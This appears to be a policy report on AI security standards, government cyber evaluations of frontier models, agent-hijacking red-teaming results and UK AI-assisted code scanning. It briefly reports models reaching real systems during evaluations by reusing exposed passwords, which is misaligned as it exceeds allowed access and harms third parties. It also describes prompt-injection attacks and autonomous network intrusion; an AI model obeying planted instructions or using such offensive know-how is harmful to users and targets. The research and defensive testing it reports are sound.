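The American government starts from a different position. NIST has published cyber security guidance for decades, and federal agencies must already apply its main catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, to their own systems. A control is a single safeguard, such as encrypting stored data or keeping logs. When NIST adapts the catalogue to AI, it therefore builds on requirements that some of its readers already have to follow.

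NIST is adapting its existing security guidance to AI in two projects. The Cyber AI Profile is the more general. A profile sets out which aims of the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's guide to managing cyber risk, matter most for a particular field. The Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems are more detailed and technical. An overlay adjusts individual controls from NIST's catalogue of security controls for one kind of system.

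The control AC-6, "least privilege", shows why the adjustment is needed. It requires an organisation to give each user, and each process acting on a user's behalf, only the access needed for their assigned tasks. This is simple for a payroll clerk, who can open the payroll but not the medical files. An AI agent is also such a process, but it works out its steps as it goes, so nobody knows in advance exactly which files it will need. The easy solution is to let it use all of its owner's permissions, but then a hostile instruction in one email can reach everything the owner can. An overlay for agents could require that the agent have its own account, that each permission expire when the task ends, and that a person approve any deletion of records or transfer of money. The British code contains the same principle, but an overlay can give an engineer settings to check.

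NIST published its concept paper, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), on 14 August 2025. The paper and its later updates describe planned overlays for five uses: generative AI such as chatbots, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers themselves. NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, the kind of model a lender might use to score loan applications, in January. That outline was still the latest draft on the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, when NIST updated the page on 20 October. The overlays for agents, where the difficulty with AC-6 is greatest, were publicly still at the planning stage.

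The profile has also been slow. ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and It's Just the Beginning* (2025) describes a concept paper in February 2025, a workshop in April and a series of meetings that summer, with contributions from more than 6,500 people. This openness fairly answers the complaint about large companies, at least for the drafting stage. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), the preliminary draft, came out on 16 December and was open for comment until 30 January 2026. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. Its current project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". Britain and ETSI went from a consultation to a formal standard in slightly less time than NIST has taken to get this far. NIST's drafts are more detailed, which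 may explain some of the difference.

"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use the term in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST renamed both projects but left its existing documents unchanged. The change has no technical meaning, but it makes it slightly harder to match American documents to European ones.

### Standards for AI agents

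On 17 February 2026 CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI, launched a programme specifically for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives it three "pillars":

- helping industry to develop standards for agents, and promoting American leadership in international standards bodies;
- supporting open-source protocols, the shared rules by which agents communicate with each other and with other software;
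- research into the security and identity of agents.

NIST plays a fairly modest part in developing the standards. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines that industry can use to write the standards. The National Science Foundation funds work on the open-source protocols. NIST also runs security evaluations, including tests of how easily an attacker can hijack an agent, and uses the results in the work on protocols.

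Two requests for comment accompanied the launch. In its request for information, open until 9 March, CAISI asked what can go wrong with agents that does not go wrong with other software. According to Pillsbury's summary, the topics were new ways to attack a system that uses tools and moves between other systems, human supervision, secure development, and how to log and investigate what an agent has done. CAISI also planned listening sessions from April with people in finance, health care and education about what stops them from using AI.

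The other request, open until 2 April, concerned a concept paper on identity and authorisation. Suppose a company's purchasing agent places an order with a supplier's sales agent. The supplier needs to know which agent placed the order, which company it works for, and whether anyone authorised it to spend £40,000. Existing systems can identify and authorise employees, who log in, and ordinary programs, which do the same thing every time. An agent may act at any hour and pass part of its task to another agent, which can make it hard to establish who approved what when something goes wrong. The paper proposed examining how far existing identity standards can handle this, and NIST may build a demonstration.

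NIST followed up the identity work with blog posts. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, Booth (2026) discussed design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. That same month, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

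On 9 November NIST (2026) published a draft update of its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, now with a focus on attacks against agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The catalogue names and sorts attacks and describes ways to limit the damage. NIST also intends it to give other standards a common vocabulary, since a requirement to resist an attack is of little use if two engineers understand the attack's name differently. On 24 November NIST announced a second draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments on how to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it.

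None of this is a formal standard for agents, and ten months was probably too little time to produce one. But federal agencies do not have to wait for one, because NSPM-11 ordered them to draw up their own baseline practices.

### Can standards keep up with the models?

The most serious objection to this approach is that it is slow. NIST published its draft profile in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and was still considering comments on it after several more generations of models. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warned that NIST's deliberate process may not keep up with the industry.

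NIST has a pilot project called "Zero Drafts", in which it quickly produces an early draft of a standard to speed up agreement. ETSI's experience suggests that this can work, since its committee needed less than twelve weeks once it had the British text. Mitch and colleagues warn that a quick draft may leave out important views, or fix a method in place before anyone knows whether it is the best one.

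Some parts of a standard go out of date faster than others. Security engineers were recommending least privilege in the 1970s, and it is still good advice for an AI agent in 2026, but a particular test or filter can be out of date within months. It therefore makes sense to put the lasting principles in the standard and the tests in separate documents that officials can replace quickly. ETSI does something close to this, with a short standard and a longer companion guide.

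But if a standard contains only lasting principles, buyers have to work out for themselves whether a product meets them. Stevie Bergman of CAISI told an audience in Washington that NIST has to equip organisations to evaluate systems and decide which is best for their own use, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). When the agent initiative began, Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of the security company Cobalt, welcomed it but told SiliconANGLE that "standards alone will not prevent abuse" and that testing has to develop in parallel. His point is sound, although Cobalt sells that kind of testing.

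### Do voluntary standards change behaviour?

AI security standards are too new to show whether companies will follow them voluntarily, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Mitch and colleagues at RAND studied American schemes that get private organisations to adopt security standards, including those for nuclear power stations, chemical plants, health records, the electricity grid, payment cards and defence contractors. They chose schemes that differed in who ran them, what they protected and whether they were compulsory. They also reviewed the literature and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cyber security between January and March 2025.

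Self-certification has had discouraging results. In the early years of the American law on health records (HIPAA), the health department relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread failures, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Pentagon also let its contractors declare that they met its cyber security rules. When auditors checked some of them in 2019, they found missing multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and poor protection of sensitive information. Although contracts made the rules compulsory, companies did not follow them consistently when nobody checked. The Pentagon now requires outside assessments for many contractors.

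The electricity grid is the clearest case of a voluntary standard that became law. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the industry set up a body to write voluntary reliability rules. Some companies did not fully follow them, and the body itself asked for legal powers. Congress granted those powers in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The move from voluntary rules to law took 40 years, and the decisive push came from the 2003 blackout rather than the quality of the standard.

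Compulsory rules can also lose their legal force. The authority behind the rules for high-risk chemical plants expired in 2023, and CISA can no longer enforce them.

From these cases Mitch and colleagues derive four elements that a scheme needs if organisations are to comply:

- **Leadership and institutional capacity**: somebody with the legal authority, money and expertise to run it. The number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, for a law that covers more than a million organisations.
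- **Security requirements**: clear expectations, which may prescribe a method, set an outcome, or vary with the risk. Chemical plants had 18 outcomes to achieve and could choose how.
- **Compliance verification**: audits, inspections, incident reports or automated scans.
- **Enforcement**: fines, the loss of a licence or contract, or publicity. The health department keeps a public list of large data breaches that people in the industry call the "wall of shame".

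Schemes had more gaps in compliance when one of these was weak. The study cannot show which kind of scheme produces the best security, because there is little public data on how often organisations in each suffer breaches. It measures compliance, which is not quite the same as security. The interviews included few current employees of AI companies, and several federal experts declined to take part during the change of administration.

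### What carries over to AI

AI should be easier to regulate than health care in one respect. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a regulator could visit all of them and tailor its requirements to each company's systems. No health department could do that with a million clinics and insurers.

Gaps in the requirements themselves are a bigger problem. Mitch and colleagues compared five existing sets of guidance, including NIST's control catalogue, with 126 measures that earlier RAND work had recommended for protecting model weights. Several of the more important measures had no detailed standard, including monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights and having a team regularly try to steal them. For now, a law requiring developers to protect their models against foreign intelligence services would have to leave much of the method to the developers.

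The study outlines three ways to get developers to follow AI standards. Congress could make the standards compulsory, with the strictest tier for models trained with more than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers of those models would face regular audits and government attempts to break into their systems. The government could instead approve developers for federal use and withdraw approval if their security weakened. Or the industry could set up its own certification body. Mitch and colleagues expect the law to achieve the most security and impose the heaviest burden, and the industry scheme to give developers the least incentive to join. They do not recommend one of the three, because the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks the models will become.

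Procurement looks like the most likely next step in the United States. It needs no new regulator, and the government has long attached security conditions to contracts. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* notes that Congress gave the Pentagon a direction on AI security in the defence authorisation act for 2026. This approach has limits already seen in other defence contracts. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees often say the existing rules keep them out of the market, and a developer that does not need federal customers can choose not to bid.

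Whichever route a government takes, the findings on self-certification suggest that the British code and the ETSI standard ought to require independent testing, rather than say that developers "should" do it. Without a requirement, a buyer has to rely on the seller's word, and the record of health providers and defence contractors gives little reason to. A requirement would not be enough without competent testers, however. Researchers who examined the scanning tools behind payment card certificates found that some missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates anyway. Those tools were looking for flaws in ordinary computer networks, which specialists have understood for decades, and AI models are harder to test.

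## How do governments test AI systems for weaknesses?

Government testers examine an AI model in two ways. They find out what it could do for an attacker, usually by giving it a simulated computer network and telling it to break in. They also attack the model themselves, for example by planting hostile instructions in an email and checking whether the model follows them. Both require software that can run the same tests on a model hundreds of times, record what it does and score the results consistently.

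### How an evaluation is built

AISI, the British institute, wrote its own software for this purpose and gives it away. AISI's *Inspect* is an open-source framework for testing large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots and most agents. Its users call an evaluation a "task", and AISI's guide divides a task into three parts:

- a dataset, usually a table in which each row holds a prompt and either the ideal answer or guidance on how to mark one;
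- a solver, which produces an answer for each row, either with a single call to the model or with a full agent that uses tools over many turns;
- a scorer, which marks the answers by comparing text, by asking another model to grade them, or by some other rule.

The 400 hostile letters to the hypothetical pensions office would make a suitable dataset, with one letter in each row. The solver would be the office's assistant, including its tool for looking up records. The scorer would search each draft reply for the record of anyone other than the sender. When the supplier moves to a newer model, the testers change one setting and run the task again. The two scores are comparable because the letters and the marking stay the same.

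Testers also give an agent an isolated environment, or sandbox, to work in, because it may run hostile programs that they do not want on their own machines. In the tests that the American centre, CAISI, describes in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the agent had a command line on a Linux system inside a container, a sealed-off software environment that stood in for the user's computer. The tools in the sandbox, the number of attempts and the amount of text the model may produce all affect the score, so two laboratories can get different results from the same questions.

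Inspect keeps a log of each run, and AISI's documentation describes a viewer for reading it. Testers need the log because a score of zero could mean that the model couldn't do the task, that it refused, or that one of its tools crashed. A perfect score can also be misleading if somebody left the answer in a file the model could open. Logs of long runs are tedious to read, and the documentation now refers users to a plugin that helps AI coding agents read them.

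By June 2026, Inspect came with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to AISI. American officials also use it. U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* is a hijacking test from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that CAISI's predecessor adapted to run on Inspect. The extended test was then added to Inspect's shared library, where Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* credits a joint exercise between the British and American institutes. OECD's *Inspect*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, brings the framework to the attention of other governments. A country with only a few testers can run the same published tests as Britain for little more than the price of the computing. Developers can also run these tests and train their models to pass them.

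NIST has its own free test software, Dioptra, which grew out of older research. It was designed mainly to measure how much worse a machine-learning model performs, for example at recognising images, when an attacker tampers with its training data or inputs. A tester chooses a model, an attack and a defence, and Dioptra records the combination so that others can repeat the experiment. Inspect is better suited to testing language models and agents because it was built around prompts, tools and long tasks.

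### From puzzles to simulated networks

AISI has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots and moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". These are easy to score because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. A data analyst might manage the easiest, while the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience in cyber security.

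Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines, recover from mistakes and avoid being noticed. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI turned to cyber ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

The Last Ones, the range AISI has reported on most, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four zones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The steps form a chain with nine named milestones. A run's score is the number of steps the model completes. AISI usually runs a model ten times and averages the scores. It stops each run at 100 million tokens, the words and parts of words that models read and write.

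In early 2026 the best model on this range was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. *Frontier AI Accelerates Cyber Attacks*, an online summary of AISI's work, reports that it completed 18 of the 32 steps (56 per cent) at a cost of £65 per run. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, gives an average of 16 steps, or half. AISI's figure is the safer one because AISI ran the test. The cost estimates are similar, as AISI elsewhere puts a full run at roughly $85, or about $850 for ten runs.

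The danger a model poses does not rise in proportion to the number of steps it completes, because the steps differ in difficulty and an intruder who gets stuck at step 16 of 32 has not taken over the network. Averages can also hide complete successes, which matter more than the average to an attacker who can try again. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the range, completed an average of 22 steps but reached the end in three of its ten runs. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, not far beyond Opus 4.6.

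The score also depends on how long the testers let a model work. AISI found that on its narrow tasks, each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, going from 10 million to 80 million tokens takes three doublings and adds 15 points, for eight times the cost. A tester with a small budget will underestimate a model, and a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service may have a larger budget. AISI's runs on these tasks cost around $10 on average at a limit of 50 million tokens, so money was not yet the main obstacle.

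### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, in two of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished it in six of ten attempts. That version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded AISI's earlier trend lines, though it was unclear whether a new trend had begun.

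AISI had expected this problem, writing in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It then built harder ones in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no way in that AISI had deliberately left, so a model had to find a route that the designers did not know about.

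AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Result |
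|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Average of 16 of 32 steps |
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 runs |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Finished 2 of 10 runs |
| May | Mythos, newer version | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 runs |
| May | Mythos, newer version | Cooling Tower | Finished 3 of 10 runs |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Failed every run |
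| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished 12 of 12 runs |

The newer model was also much cheaper. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines that mentioned five hours referred to its fastest run, which cost about $50.

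AISI was most struck that the models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. This matters because a checklist can prepare a defender for known techniques, but gives much less protection against an attacker who invents new ones.

### What the Zero Energy result shows

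AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards before the test, so the result indicates what an attacker could do after stealing a model or bypassing its safeguards, not what an ordinary customer can do with the public version.

For several reasons, the network was easier to attack than a well-defended company's. Its computers ran automated security software, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. One built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had planned. The models had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they in effect started like an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI will test the two starting points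 separately in the next version of the range.

The lack of internet access and human advice may also have held the models back. AISI thinks larger budgets or better supporting software could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so it offered fewer ways in but was easier to explore.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September report by the private evaluation company Irregular, reached a different conclusion from AISI. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. AISI's configuration error might explain some of the difference, or the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular also measured evasion, the ability to avoid detection, which Zero Energy could not measure. GPT-6 Astra, which beat Zero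 Energy every time, succeeded in 52 per cent of the evasion tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed Zero Energy every time, succeeded in 51 per cent.

The result is therefore strong evidence that a model can get through a well-configured network on its own, but it provides little information about whether the model could do so while a competent security team was watching. Many organisations have no such team, so for them the lack of defenders in the test is realistic.

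### How far open-weight models trail

A government that knows what the best closed models can do also wants to know when anyone will be able to download a similarly capable model. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer monitor how they use it or withdraw it.

In mid-2026 AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI measured the gap by matching an open model to the closed model with the most similar results and comparing their release dates. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but on the cyber ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

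If the same gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September 2026, a model of similar ability would be free to download some time between January and April 2027. The gap may not apply, because Opus 4.6 came out before the big jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. But the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they probably underestimated those models slightly.

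AISI also estimates that a range run costing $85 with either Opus model would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. DeepSeek's model did considerably worse on The Last Ones, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The capability gap gives defenders time to fix their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

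### Tests of whether an attacker can hijack an agent

The attack that worked on the pensions assistant is of a kind that CAISI calls agent hijacking and others call indirect prompt injection. In each test, an agent gets a legitimate task and comes across data containing a hostile instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction.

CAISI's best-known result dates from January 2025, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff tested an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The strongest attack in the existing ETH Zurich test succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers from the American and British institutes then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81 per cent of the time. They measured success on tasks they had not used to develop the attacks. The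 attacks also worked in three simulated settings that they were not designed for.

Both measurements tested the same model, and the success rate of attacks rose from 11 to 81 per cent only because more effort went into attacking it. A buyer who saw only the 11 per cent would have thought the agent fairly safe. The model is now two years old, so the 81 per cent does not show how often attacks succeed against current agents. However, a low score on a published test may still mean only that the developer has already dealt with the published attacks.

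Attacks are also more likely to succeed when they are repeated. CAISI took five hostile tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate across the tasks rose from 57 per cent for a single attempt to 80 per cent. If each attempt had a 57 per cent chance of success on every task, virtually all the tasks would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The average reached only 80 per cent because the model resisted some tasks far better than others. CAISI therefore recommends reporting each task separately, since a single average also gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand.

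### The public red-teaming competition

AISI and CAISI can employ only a limited number of red teamers, so they have also drawn on the public. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. AISI and several AI developers sponsored it, and CAISI contributed to the analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models, and that at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

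*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In the 41 scenarios, agents used tools such as email, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and an AI model scored the reply from 0 to 10 against criteria for that scenario.

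Success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not comparable with CAISI's 81 per cent, because CAISI reported the success of its single best attack, whereas the competition counted every attempt. Participants asked for a judgement on only about a quarter of their attempts, and nearly 13 per cent of those succeeded.

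A low success rate gives limited reassurance when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.5 per cent, 200 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. At 8.5 per cent, ten attempts give a 59 per cent chance. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent: attackers learn from their failures, and some scenarios are harder than others. It suggests that the most resistant model made an attacker's work perhaps 20 times longer without making it impossible.

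Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. Participants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would usually have to guess. Most of the models also ran with their extended reasoning switched off. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, which is a reason for some caution because it ranks their companies' models. However, the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

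The ranking is still useful to buyers. A model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance to attack, so an office cannot assume that the most capable model is the safest. It cannot judge safety by the developer's nationality either. CAISI's own evaluation found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones, but the most vulnerable model in the competition was American.

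Attacks that worked against the more resistant models often worked against the weaker ones too, but the reverse was much less common. A government with few red teamers could therefore concentrate them on the most resistant model and reuse the attacks they find there against the others.

### Why tests wear out

A test that every good model passes can no longer show which model is more capable or how fast models are improving. Cyber security tests have repeatedly become too easy in this way. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, another cyber test. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag challenges may be close to the point where every good model passes them, and that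 future tests should include active defenders.

Tests of resistance go out of date for a different reason. Once an attack is public, developers can train their models to ignore it, and the score improves even if a slightly different attack would still work. Dziemian and colleagues therefore plan to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios and current models. They published the test environment but withheld most of the successful attacks, which also avoids giving criminals working methods. The American benchmark for hacking ability is classified for similar reasons. However, outside researchers cannot check whether a secret test is any good.

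The models are improving faster than testers can build harder tests. Zero Energy took five months to prepare, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI can still compare the models' speed and cost on this range, as it did with the two Astra models, but the success rate can't go above 100 per cent. AISI also plans to run other companies' models on the range, which will at least allow a comparison between developers.

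### What happens outside the simulation

Tests on a cyber range cannot show how often people will use an AI system's abilities in real attacks. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyber-attacks. Safeguards may have stopped some attackers, others may not have adopted the new models yet, and victims may not have noticed some intrusions. Tests cannot distinguish between these explanations. A ministry also cannot use a range to find out whether its own software is safe, because that requires scanning the real code.

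Tests can also cause harm outside the simulation. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A tester who removes a model's safeguards and orders it to attack has to be certain that the model can reach only the intended target. AISI had run some earlier tests with a connection to the open internet, but it kept Zero Energy offline. This makes the test safer but slightly less realistic, because real attackers can look things up.

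### What developers change afterwards

Developers strengthen their models around the time of government tests, but it is hard to tell how much the tests contribute. Thesis9 reports OpenAI's statement that AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and that the company then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for users who want broader access. AISI's tests ran from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety documentation four days later, on 17 November. That is very little time to design new safeguards, so OpenAI had probably prepared most of them already. AISI's more certain contribution was independent support for OpenAI's decision to put the model in the company's highest category of cyber risk.

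OpenAI's figures for the previous model are more impressive, but they come from its own tests. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's safety overview, the company fixes weaknesses that internal and external testers find, then reruns the old attacks to make sure that they still fail. The pensions office followed the same routine with its 400 letters.

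The competition linked testing more directly to fixing the weaknesses found. Each developer that took part received the attacks on its own models and can use them in training. AISI and CAISI received the full set, which they can use to write better tests. CAISI's earlier experiment suggests that such training may have limited effect. The version of Claude it tested was much more resistant to known attacks than its predecessor, which suggests that Anthropic had worked on defending against them, but the red teamers' new attacks still succeeded four times out of five.

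## Can governments use AI to find and fix software flaws?

In 2026 the British government began using frontier models to scan its own code for flaws. Scanning was quick and cheap, but checking the results and repairing the code still took skilled people. That work limits how much a government can gain from the models.

### The British hackathons

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and the technology ministry, held weekly hackathons for a month with staff from nine government organisations. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked with them. According to GC3's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (June 2026), the organisers gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. Each week the teams could build on what had already worked.

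The scans covered only public code. British departments publish new source code by default, so attackers can read it too, which is a good reason to start there. It was also practical, because the code had already gone through checks before publication and departments could send it to an AI company with very little further review. Code that no outsider has ever read may well contain more mistakes.

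The participants reported 407 findings. The worst would have let an outsider get past a login, read private data or run their own programs on a government system. Departments already knew about some of the findings and had other safeguards that made them harmless, while others were new. GC3 reports that departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and that it saw no sign of anyone exploiting any of the findings.

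It describes one critical flaw in the code behind an important digital service. The project used GitHub Actions, which runs scripts automatically in response to events in a code repository. When a stranger proposes a change to a project, GitHub normally limits what these scripts can do until someone approves. But an old script in this project ran whenever anyone commented on a proposed change, so the usual protection did not apply. The script copied text from the comment into its deployment settings, and a later step executed that text as a command.

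A stranger who wrote a comment in the right format could therefore run a program on the machine that handled the project's automation. They might then have stolen the automation's access token, approved their own changes and altered the list of trusted contributors. As in the hypothetical pensions office, the system treated an outsider's text as an instruction, but this flaw did not involve AI.

### Three ways to build a scanner

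One team built a chain of six AI agents, called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each agent read and challenged the previous one's work. In one case, the chain lowered a finding's rating after identifying a backup mechanism. A team member then checked every line by hand before passing anything on.

Another team began with ordinary scanners, which look for fixed patterns such as a password left in the code or an outdated component. The scanners produced a ranked list of leads. A model then read the source code behind each lead and compared it with public catalogues of common weaknesses. Other agents tried to combine the findings into a route that an attacker could follow, because two small flaws can be dangerous together. For example, one flaw might reveal a user's identity number, and another might let anyone who knows that number open the account. A last stage checked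 whether the result was plausible.

A third department audited hundreds of its services and turned what it learned into five "Skills", sets of written instructions that Anthropic's Claude loads for a particular job. Someone who had not taken part in the audit could then run the same checks on another repository.

GC3 published only a combined total, so outsiders cannot tell which design found the most flaws or raised the fewest false alarms. GC3 concluded that the design of the process mattered more than the choice of model, and that many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well. This would help a country that depends on foreign suppliers. The United States cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models on 12 June, and *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) noted that the effect on the hackathons was unclear. A department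 with a well-designed process could probably have carried on with a slightly weaker model. However, GC3 has not published a controlled comparison, and the choice of model seems to matter more for longer attacks.

### What £32 per finding leaves out

Using the models for the month cost £13,000, or about £32 for each of the 407 findings. That is very little for professional security work, but it covers only what the government paid for tokens.

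The largest omission is staff time. The teams met in person every week, wrote their own tools and checked the results, with help from specialists the government employs for other work. GC3 doesn't say how many hours this took. If an expert needed two hours to check each finding, at £60 an hour, the checking alone would cost nearly £49,000, almost four times the bill for the models. These figures are illustrative, but tokens would be the main expense only if staff had spent very few hours on the work. The £32 also leaves out the cost of writing, testing and installing the fixes.

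The number of findings is also a problem because it includes flaws that departments already knew about or had made harmless in other ways. If these were half of the total, each new and relevant finding would have cost £64 in tokens. The average cost also doesn't help much in deciding whether to do more, because some findings are worth far more than others. Finding the GitHub flaw would be well worth several hundred pounds, but £32 is too much to spend on finding a weakness that another safeguard already blocks.

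### From nine organisations to 18 departments

GC3 planned a second phase with more departments, more models and, for the first time, closed code. On 12 October the government said it would extend the programme. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the two pilots helped to identify and fix "over a thousand potential cyber vulnerabilities". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, is to lead the work with the cyber and security ministers.

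On 1 December, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport confirmed a fuller count that The i Paper had reported. According to *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026), the scans, by then called Project Dromos, had produced 1,352 findings in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, or about 2.5 per repository. The government attributes this total to both pilots, so it probably includes the original 407, which would mean the second phase added 945.

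Chapman notes that the government has not broken the total down by severity or department. It could include a few hundred serious weaknesses or a handful among many trivial ones. Officials have also described the repairs differently. In October the Cabinet Office wrote that the pilots had helped to fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, but in December officials said only that departments had dealt with all the critical ones. The narrower December claim is safer because a department can deal with a finding by confirming that it needs no repair.

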